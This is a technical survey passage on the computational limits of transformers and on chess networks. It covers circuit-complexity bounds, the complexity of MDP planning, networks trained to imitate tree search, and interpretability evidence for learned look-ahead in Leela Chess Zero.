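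*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with enough padding, looped about $(\log n)^d$ times, can solve exactly the problems in the class TC$^d$. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this holds only if precision grows with the input. At constant precision, the same number of loops gives AC$^d$, the corresponding class without threshold gates.

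| Computation allowed | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Fixed layers, one pass | Only problems in TC0 |
| Fixed layers, polynomially more width | Only problems in TC0 |
| Fixed layers, about $\log n$ written steps | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ layers, one pass | Some problems probably outside TC0, including connectivity |
| Loops growing as a power of $\log n$, with padding | Problems in NC |
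| Fixed layers, about $n$ written steps | Some problems probably outside TC0, including the cup problem |
| Fixed layers, polynomially many written steps | All of P |

The results on what transformers can do assume somewhat idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions divide attention evenly among the highest-scoring tokens and modify the standard normalization step, which rescales activations between layers. Their upper limits on what transformers can compute don't depend on these changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that how theorists model normalization can drastically change what a transformer can compute.

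### Planning under uncertainty

Connectivity is an easy kind of planning, because each move has only one possible result. A *Markov decision process* is a more general model. In each of its states, a planner chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The goal is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward.

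The standard method works backward from the end. If $V_t(s)$ is the best expected reward from state $s$ at time $t$, then

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. Computing the values at each time step requires the values from the step after it, so a 16-step plan takes 16 rounds.

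In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked whether a shortcut like doubling exists for finding the best policy. They proved that this problem is *P-complete*, meaning that it is in P and that an easily computed translation can turn any other problem in P into a Markov decision process. If shallow circuits could solve every Markov decision process, they could therefore solve every problem in P, and no polynomial-time computation would need a long sequence of steps. Most theorists doubt that, so Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that highly parallel methods most likely can't solve the problem.

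They also showed that parallel methods work very well when each action has only one possible result. Then the best 16-step route through a given midpoint consists of the best eight-step route to it and the best eight-step route from it. When chance is involved, the first eight steps might end in many different states, and the best choices depend on the values of all those states. A planner can work out the first half separately only by keeping a plan for each combination of values those states might have.

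Planning is harder still when the planner can't see exactly which state it is in. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version is complete for *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*) found cases ranging from ones that can be solved by highly parallel computation to ones that need exponential memory, depending on the type of policy and how the input describes the process. So it makes little sense to ask how much depth planning needs in general.

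### Which limits are unproved

Most of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass stays within TC0, but the claim that it can't solve every Markov decision process also requires TC0 to be smaller than P. For looped transformers, the corresponding conjecture is that NC is smaller than P.

The partially observed case is an exception because its limit doesn't depend on the conjectures. Any problem in the version of TC0 that applies to transformers needs only a logarithmic amount of memory, and some problems in PSPACE provably need more. A fixed-depth transformer that meets the precision assumption therefore can't solve every partially observed problem exactly.

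Recent proofs by AI systems have changed much of complexity theory without settling these questions. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. Separating them is hard partly because a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails.

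Popular conjectures can also be wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis set a minimum on the time any algorithm needs to solve a standard logic problem, and researchers had used it to derive many other hardness results. It was a more specific claim than NC ≠ P, and its failure doesn't obviously make NC = P more likely. Still, a safety case that relied on an unproved limit would have to allow for the possibility that the limit is false.

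### Worst cases and stored answers

Even if all the conjectures are true, they imply little about any particular network. The limits are asymptotic, meaning that they apply once inputs are large enough, and the theorems don't give that size. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small inputs.

These limits also mostly apply to solving every case exactly, while a planner may need only a good answer to a typical case. Suppose a planner halves a reward's value for each step of delay. Ten rounds of the backward calculation then give every state's value to within about a thousandth of the largest value, because later rewards add very little. If each step reduces a reward's value by only 10%, the same accuracy takes 66 rounds. A shallow network might therefore plan well for the near future but badly for goals that depend on distant rewards.

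A larger gap is that the P-completeness result assumes a planner that receives the whole decision process as input and has never seen it before. A network that always works in the same environment can rely on amortization instead. If the map of 17 towns never changes, the network can learn the best first move for each of the 289 pairs of start and destination during training. It then needs only one look-up to choose a move, whether the route has two edges or 16. A chess policy network also works with the same rules in every game, although chess has too many positions to store separately.

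As Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted, a large enough table can overcome any limit on depth. In the depth-3 circuit from Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the number of gates can double with each extra bit of input. A table for 20 bits needs about a million entries, one for 40 bits about a trillion, and one for 100 bits more than $10^{30}$. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token prompts.

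A network of limited size therefore can't store a complete table of answers for any realistic range of questions, but it could still store answers for common situations, or compact rules that each cover many situations. It can also combine stored answers with new calculation. For example, if its weights already hold useful ten-step sequences, four rounds of doubling could in principle join them into a plan of 160 steps. The theory implies that a shallow network will fail on some sufficiently large and unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show which ones, and making a harmful plan might not be among them.

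## Playing strength of chess networks trained to imitate search

For years, programmers have trained networks to reproduce the results of a search in chess and similar board games, where playing strength is easy to measure. This work shows how well a network with a fixed number of layers can play a game that has far too many positions to store.

### How a network learns from a tree search

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a training loop called *expert iteration*, in which the expert is a search program and the apprentice is a neural network. The apprentice plays games to produce positions, the expert searches each position for a good move, and the apprentice trains to predict that move. The expert then uses the improved apprentice to choose which moves to examine first, so it finds better moves in the next round.

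The method was tested on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first expert ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on about 400,000 of its moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that expert without searching. An expert guided by an apprentice then beat the unguided expert in 97% of games.

DeepMind's AlphaZero works in much the same way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out. Its expert is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly walking down from the current position. At each position $s$ it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

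$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result found so far after that move, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). $P$ is the probability the network gave the move before the search. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. When the walk reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program uses that estimate to update $Q$ along the whole path. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network may rate the move highly at first, but if the search finds a dangerous reply, $Q$ falls and the search shifts its visits to a safer move.

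After the search, AlphaZero converts the visit counts into a target probability $\pi_a$ for each move. The network outputs its own probabilities $p_a$ and a predicted result $v$. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

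where $z$ is the actual result of the game. The first term improves the predicted result and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term is the *cross-entropy* between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two match.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the search then visits them 60, 30 and 10 times. With $c=1.5$, the value Braun uses, the exploration terms now stand at about 0.05, 0.24 and 0.41. The first move therefore gets another visit only if its $Q$ is about 0.2 higher than the second move's. The search has overruled the network's first choice, and the target is

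$$\pi=(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1).$$

The cross-entropy is

$$-0.6\ln 0.2-0.3\ln 0.5-0.1\ln 0.3\approx 1.29,$$

and its minimum, which the network would reach by matching the target exactly, is about 0.90. A network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the loss with respect to those scores is simply $p-\pi$, or $(-0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$. Moving the scores one full step against the slope changes the probabilities to about 31%, 43% and 26% and lowers the loss to 1.09. Real training changes the weights, not the scores directly, and averages over thousands of positions, so each one has a much smaller effect.

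The target doesn't include the dangerous reply or any other line the search examined. The network can fit the target by recognizing a pattern, doing its own calculation, or both, and the loss is the same in each case.

The second and third numbers do matter. Anthony and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the expert's chosen move. It predicted that move about as well as the network trained on visit shares, with an error rate of 47.0% against the other's 47.7%, but was about 50 Elo points weaker. *Elo* ratings predict results from the rating difference $D$ between two players. The higher-rated player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, which gives 57% for a lead of 50 points, 64% for 100 points and 91% for 400.

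### Stockfish as the teacher

The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of visit counts. They predicted which of 128 equal ranges contained Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The three main networks, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights, earned Elo ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 in a tournament among chess programs.

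The largest network was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. The difference of almost 600 points comes from the opponents, since an Elo rating only measures strength relative to the group of players that produced it. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls.

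In the engine tournament, the Stockfish version that supplied the training data scored 2711, about 400 points more than the best network trained on that data. It is less clear how much the larger networks gained from their size. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same three networks against Stockfish, the smallest scored 2403, the middle one 2584 and the largest 2505.

### Chessformer

The strongest networks that play without search now come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced its *Chessformer* design, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The design also gives the attention mechanism extra information about how squares relate, because a distant square on a bishop's diagonal can matter more than an adjacent one. The training games came from an older network of about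 100 million weights that searched 600 positions per move.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version called Leela-CF. It has 15 layers, and its extra information about squares changes with the position. Like its predecessor, it can either play the move with the highest probability after a single pass or evaluate the position after every legal move and pick the best move, which is again a search one move deep. All ratings below are relative to Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, with its rating fixed at 2299.

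| Network | Weights | Passes per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | 270 million | One per legal move | 2299 |
| Chessformer, 2024 | 243 million | One | 2347 |
| Chessformer, 2024 | 243 million | One per legal move | 2385 |
| Leela-CF, 2026 | 191 million | One | 2374 |
| Leela-CF, 2026 | 191 million | One per legal move | 2466 |

The single-pass rating rose by 27 points between the two versions, which is within the margin of error, but Leela-CF needs about 40% less computation per pass. Leela-CF also became stronger than the network that generated its training games. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that using a convolutional network or a Chessformer in the teacher's search made almost no difference. They concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than the kind of network it uses.

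Leela's older convolutional network has 40 layers and slightly more weights than Leela-CF, yet it scores only 2096 in a single pass. A convolution combines information from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to connect opposite corners of the board, while attention can connect them in one. In a separate comparison of small networks with eight layers each, Monroe and colleagues gained 83 points just by changing how the network represents the relations between squares. So a network can become much stronger without more layers, and a deep network may use some of its layers to move information around rather than to look further ahead.

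A rating measures the average quality of a network's moves across the positions that come up in its games. It doesn't show how the network chose them, and even a simple rule, like adding up the boxes in the two-move game, can score well. A network could also look several moves ahead and still lose because it misjudges the positions it foresees.

### From imitating a search to playing without one

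Forced checkmates are a more direct test of calculation than whole games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tested BT4 on puzzles with a forced mate in one to five moves. BT4 is a 15-layer Leela network with the same design as Leela-CF, and it had beaten a player rated over 2100 by five games to none. Miłosz and colleagues also tested BT4, with slightly stricter puzzles for mate in five. The network runs a new forward pass on each of its turns, and it solves a puzzle only if every move it makes keeps the forced mate.

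A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the correct first move. If the remaining puzzle is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, dividing the network's success rate on mates in five by its success rate on mates in four gives a rough estimate of how often it finds the first move.

| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
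| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network gets worse gradually as the mates get longer, whereas one that relied only on searching exactly three moves ahead would do well up to mate in three and then fail abruptly. It may calculate further in some positions than in others, or it may recognize promising first moves without calculating the rest, since many long mates begin with a familiar kind of check or sacrifice.

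Miłosz and colleagues wanted to know how much of the network's weakness came from its training. They describe two ways imitating a search differs from playing without one. First, visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. A sharp attack may be right only for a program that can calculate every reply later on. Second, the training games came from a player that searched. A weaker player makes different mistakes and ends up in positions the stronger one would have avoided, so the network gets less training on them.

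To correct both problems, they let the network play against itself without any search and learn from the results. Let $v(s)$ be its expected score for the player to move at position $s$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If a move $a$ leads to position $s'$, where the opponent is to move, the move's *advantage* is

$$A(s,a)=\big(1-v(s')\big)-v(s).$$

If a player expects 0.50 before a move and the opponent expects 0.42 after it, the advantage is 0.08, and training makes the move more likely. (A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the estimate for $s'$, which makes training more stable.)

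Left to itself, this process narrows the network's play too much. It can't reward moves that it no longer tries, and without a safeguard the network ended up playing one opening line 99.9% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

$$\beta\sum_a q_a\log\frac{q_a}{p_a},$$

where $q_a$ is the probability the original network gives move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability the new one gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows large if the new network abandons a move that the original thought promising. In the main version they also made play less random once the outcome was nearly certain, so that training concentrated on undecided positions.

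After 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on mate-in-four puzzles. Playing strength increased by about 12 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. The highest-rated version was 17 points above the original, but Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many runs exaggerates the gain.

The improvement came almost entirely from positions where the original network had ranked the correct move near the top. In 71% of the positions it got wrong, the correct move was its second choice, and training fixed 29% of those. Training fixed 11% of the positions where the correct move was third, and none where it was sixth or lower. It also fixed none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the correct move less than a 5% chance. So the extra mates in four aren't good evidence that the network learned to calculate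 further. Earlier interpretability work on a related network also suggests that the last layers sometimes override a winning move found in earlier layers. Testing only the top answer of such a system can therefore understate what it could do after a little more training.

In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network for the same 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions only. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, the highest in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored only about one point in five against the original. They attribute the decline to the choice of positions. Every puzzle contains a winning idea, while most positions in a game don't, so the control presumably learned to look for winning ideas that weren't there. Another version, trained with a standard method for encouraging exploration, reached 94.9% on the puzzles and gained no measurable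 strength. A network can therefore get better at short tactical calculations while becoming a weaker player overall.

### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied how much search a better-trained network can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' depth, width and training time. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the run-time computation, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

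The result surprised Jones, who had thought that much less computation was needed at run time than in training and hadn't expected one to replace the other so easily. He later decided that the key difference is that a search only has to solve the current position, while training has to prepare for all of them. Strength also rose smoothly with training computation, without the sudden jump that learning to search might produce. But every player he measured used a 64-position tree search, which could have hidden a jump in what the networks did alone. Hex on a 9×9 board is also small enough that his best players were about as good as a perfect one. This left almost no room for a stronger player to do better, so trading run-time computation for training may look more favorable than it would in chess.

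In chess, the same network still plays much better with search than without it. The ratings in this table come from three different scales, so they are comparable only within each row or between rows from the same source.

| Network | Source | Search | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 400 simulations | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Ruoss and colleagues | 400 simulations | 2292 | 2858 |
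| ChessLFM | *CHSM8* | Depth 3 | 1687 | 2001 |
| Braun's network | Braun | 100 simulations | 1658 | 2456 |
| Braun's network | Braun | 100,000 simulations | 1658 | 3251 |

Braun's network has only 6.3 million weights and trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The first 100 search simulations add about 800 rating points, enough for an expected score of 99% against the network alone. Going from 100 to 1,000 simulations adds another 469 points, and the next two tenfold increases add 189 and 137. Search adds about 310 points to ChessLFM's rating and makes each move take 30 times as long.

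Better networks may narrow this gap without closing it. Replacing Leela's convolutional network with Leela-CF added 278 points in single-pass play but only 105 to 112 when both versions searched. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different opponents and openings, but it suggests that the newer network can find some good moves on its own that the older one needed search to find. With search, Leela versions that use Chessformer networks have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Full engines remain the strongest players. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on yet another scale.

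### Positions unlike the training data

Explicit search should generalize better than stored answers to unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move in one pass. They removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on the same color of square. Both can arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece.

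The network learned the rules well enough to apply them in these unfamiliar positions. At least 96% of its moves were legal in nearly every test. On puzzles with the excluded kinds of position, it found the whole solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary ones. On positions from real games the drop was larger. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary positions but only about 30% of those with extra pieces or same-colored bishops. Mészáros and colleagues also made extreme positions with up to 15 white knights. There, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. (Several moves probably win in many of these positions, so this is a harsh test.)

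The network then played whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it came third of six. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, it came fifth, falling from 88 points above the group's average to 110 below. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last.

Against opponents on Lichess, however, it was about as good at Chess960 (rated 1571) as at ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides. Stockfish searches for its moves the same way wherever the pieces start.

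Millidge's account of amortized optimization predicts the loss of strength in Chess960, but that loss doesn't rule out some internal look-ahead. A network that worked out the next few moves correctly would still have to evaluate the resulting positions, and it learned to do that from ordinary games. In Horde, Black wins by capturing every white piece, but nothing in the network's input indicates that the goal has changed, so even a network with a good internal search would search for moves that serve the wrong goal.

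## Look-ahead found inside chess networks

A network's moves alone can't show whether it worked out a later move or recognized a familiar kind of position. To find out, researchers have examined *activations*, the numbers a network computes in each layer. Most of this work uses policy networks from Leela Chess Zero, run without the tree search normally used with them.

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each layer has 768 numbers for each square. The network scores a move from the final numbers on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner's team guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares where those moves take place, which gave them specific places to look.

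### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's next turn after the opponent replies. In their main example, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move while still choosing the knight move.

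"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. It excludes any puzzle in which a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gives one of the winning player's moves more than a 10% chance, since a simple heuristic might find that move. It keeps the rest only if the large Leela network gives each of the winning player's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. This leaves about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the total.

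Selecting puzzles this way is a reasonable way to find look-ahead if it exists, because nobody knows which line to look for when the network gets a puzzle wrong. But the results describe only hard tactical positions that the network solves, and don't show how much of its ordinary play depends on look-ahead. Requiring an obvious reply also reduces the tree of possible continuations to nearly a single line.

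### Swapping the activations on one square

*Activation patching* measures how much a network's answer depends on one part of the network. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered board where the winning move was no longer good. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing the 768 numbers at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move's probability falls sharply, the original numbers must have held information the network needed.

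The alteration should matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. For each puzzle, the team generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept the ones that pushed the large network's probability for the winning move below 10% without much effect on the weak network. From these, they used the one that changed the weak network's output least.

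They measured the effects in *log odds*, which for a probability $p$ are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and a drop of 1 takes it to about 27%.

In the knight example, the altered square is h6, on the same file as the final checkmate. Patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers h4, where the rook will land, becomes important, and in the late layers g6, where the knight will land, matters most. The average over all the puzzles follows the same sequence. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

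The comparison uses the strongest of 61 squares, so the third move's square probably doesn't stand out just because some squares are always busier than others. The opponent's landing square didn't stand out in the same way, which is odd for a network that calculates a line of play. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

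The effects also vary a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects are usually large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none. The team could explain many of these exceptions after looking at them, though Jenner added that such after-the-fact explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

### An attention head that connects two moves

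Information stored on h4 must reach g6 to influence the knight move, and attention carries it there. Each layer of the network has 24 *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes a 64×64 grid of weights that set how much information every square takes from every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

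They then tested that weight by *ablation*, which means setting part of a network to zero and seeing what changes. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing this one weight lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for every position, so it would be surprising for one to matter this much unless it had a specific function. But in most puzzles the drop was smaller, so this connection can't be the only way the network uses the third move.

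Other heads seem to help the network work out what the third move would achieve. The team found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow a bishop's moves and 29 that follow a rook's. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. To test this, the team cut the connections leading out of the landing square in the heads for that type of piece. They left the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square, had little effect. The rook isn't on h4 yet, so heads that only tracked current attacks would probably matter much less there.

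These findings depend on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. Where the two squares differ, the effects are weaker, and the result for the layer-12 head reverses, with the other 4,095 weights mattering more than the single one. That head may specialize in sacrifices.

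### Reading the third move from the activations

A *probe* is a small model that tries to extract some piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues gave theirs the same form as an attention weight. It scores each square $y$ as a possible landing square for the third move by computing

$$h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1},$$

where $h_y$ holds the 768 numbers on that square and $h_{t_1}$ holds those on the first move's landing square. Training adjusts the matrices $U$ and $V$, which contain about 49,000 numbers between them. The probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it found the right square 92% of the time. When the team trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, it reached only 15%, so the trained network must supply most of the information.

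A probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects, and Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone, he would have doubted any claim about mechanism. Patching and ablation show cause and effect, but connecting those effects to future moves takes some interpretation. A stronger experiment would combine the two approaches by writing a different future move into the activations and checking whether the network changes its present move accordingly. The team had no such result. Subtracting the direction found by the probe often hurt the network's play, but so did other, random changes.

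### Up to seven moves, in some patterns

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer lines in the same network, including 2,200 puzzles with seven moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square has some effect in most kinds of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because a probe finds its landing square with low accuracy, though more accurately than in a random network. Seven moves, four by the player and three replies, make up a forced mate in four. Cruz thinks seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

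How well the network looks ahead depends on where the pieces land. When the first two moves are an exchange on one square, the next two are an exchange on another, and the fifth lands on a new square, patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect. Patching it has almost no effect if the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. Similarly, the layer-12 head responds when a move follows an exchange on a different square, whether at the start of the line or later. This head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in longer lines without checkmate.

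The network therefore uses some of the same mechanisms at several look-ahead distances, which separate three-move tricks would not require. But the results depend more on whether the last two moves landed on the same square than they should if the network used a general procedure for following moves. They look more like the product of a few reusable mechanisms for common tactical patterns. Probing also finds information about the opponent's moves that patching misses, so the network may represent those moves in a more scattered form.

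The newer BT4 network's accuracy on mate puzzles is a rough check on the seven-move limit. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports BT4's accuracy on 20,000 puzzles for each length up to mate in four, and on 5,000 mates in five.

| Forced mate in | Moves in the line | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.6% |
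| 5 | 9 | 70.7% |

If BT4 relied on looking ahead to the mate but could not look past the seventh move, it should do much worse on mate-in-five puzzles. Its score drops by only seven percentage points, so BT4 may look further ahead than the older network, or it may find the first move of a long mate without looking ahead to the end.

Nor is it clear that each extra move of look-ahead takes extra layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the desired skill rating as an input. Litman ablated each of its 128 attention heads in turn and computed the average depth of the heads that mattered,

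$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average deeper by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen together. For checkmates, Litman measured how much further the winning move shifted than the best alternative in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The measurements follow a change of skill setting and cover only attention heads, so they don't rule out that long lines need more layers, but they give no sign of it.

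### Comparing two lines of play

A search has to compare alternative lines as well as look ahead along one. Cruz collected 609 positions with two good lines of three moves each, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one-half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. So a later move in one line affects the choice between the two.

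Jenner described a related test to Filan, which the team tried on a few positions and never published. In each position, two different first moves led to checkmate. Interfering with either one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both made the estimate fall. That is what one would expect if the network takes the better of the two lines,

$$\max(v_1,v_2),$$

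because one winning line is enough. The team didn't find an easy way to collect many positions of this kind, so the result remains an anecdote.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* offers broader evidence that BT4 handles candidate moves in parallel. Its method approximates each layer with a large set of *features*, only 30 of which are active on a square at a time. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing knight stands here". For each of the network's top two moves, the researchers identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features. The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move. The approximation loses some of what the real layers compute, but such small overlaps would be hard to explain if the network ran every candidate through one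 common calculation.

None of this shows a tree search. As in the two-move game with the boxes, a search has to consider the opponent's possible replies and assume the worst one. Jenner's team chose puzzles with one obvious reply, which makes the experiments much easier to interpret but means they don't test whether the network compares replies. The network could also process candidate moves separately by judging each one quickly, without considering any replies. Jenner told Filan that the team had hoped to find a clear search tree in Leela but settled for the broader idea of look-ahead.

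### Winning moves that the last layers discard

The *logit lens* shows what a network would answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It removes the contributions of all later layers and passes what is left to the network's output stage. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted it to the network that Jenner's team had studied. They then played the moves from different layers against each other in a tournament.

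| Moves read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, then more than doubles by the final layer. The middle layers probably do more than the ratings reflect. Patching shows that information about the third move matters most around layers 10 and 11, before the head in layer 12 moves it to the square where the output stage can use it.

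The lens also revealed puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the full network plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filters as Jenner's team and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. After the first move is played for it, the network gives every later winning move a probability above 50%. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are only mates in two.

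The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square has an unusually large effect in the same layers. Removing the single weight in the layer-12 head again lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe reads the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. So the mechanism is still working, even though the network plays the wrong move.

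The network seems to prefer safe play. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last round of attention and loses that rank only in the final processing step, which handles each square separately. The training objective doesn't explain these failures. When Sandmann's team ran Leela's training search on these positions, it visited the winning move most in 99.4% of them, so a network that matched its training target would have solved almost all of them. Caution presumably works well in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in positions where it doesn't.

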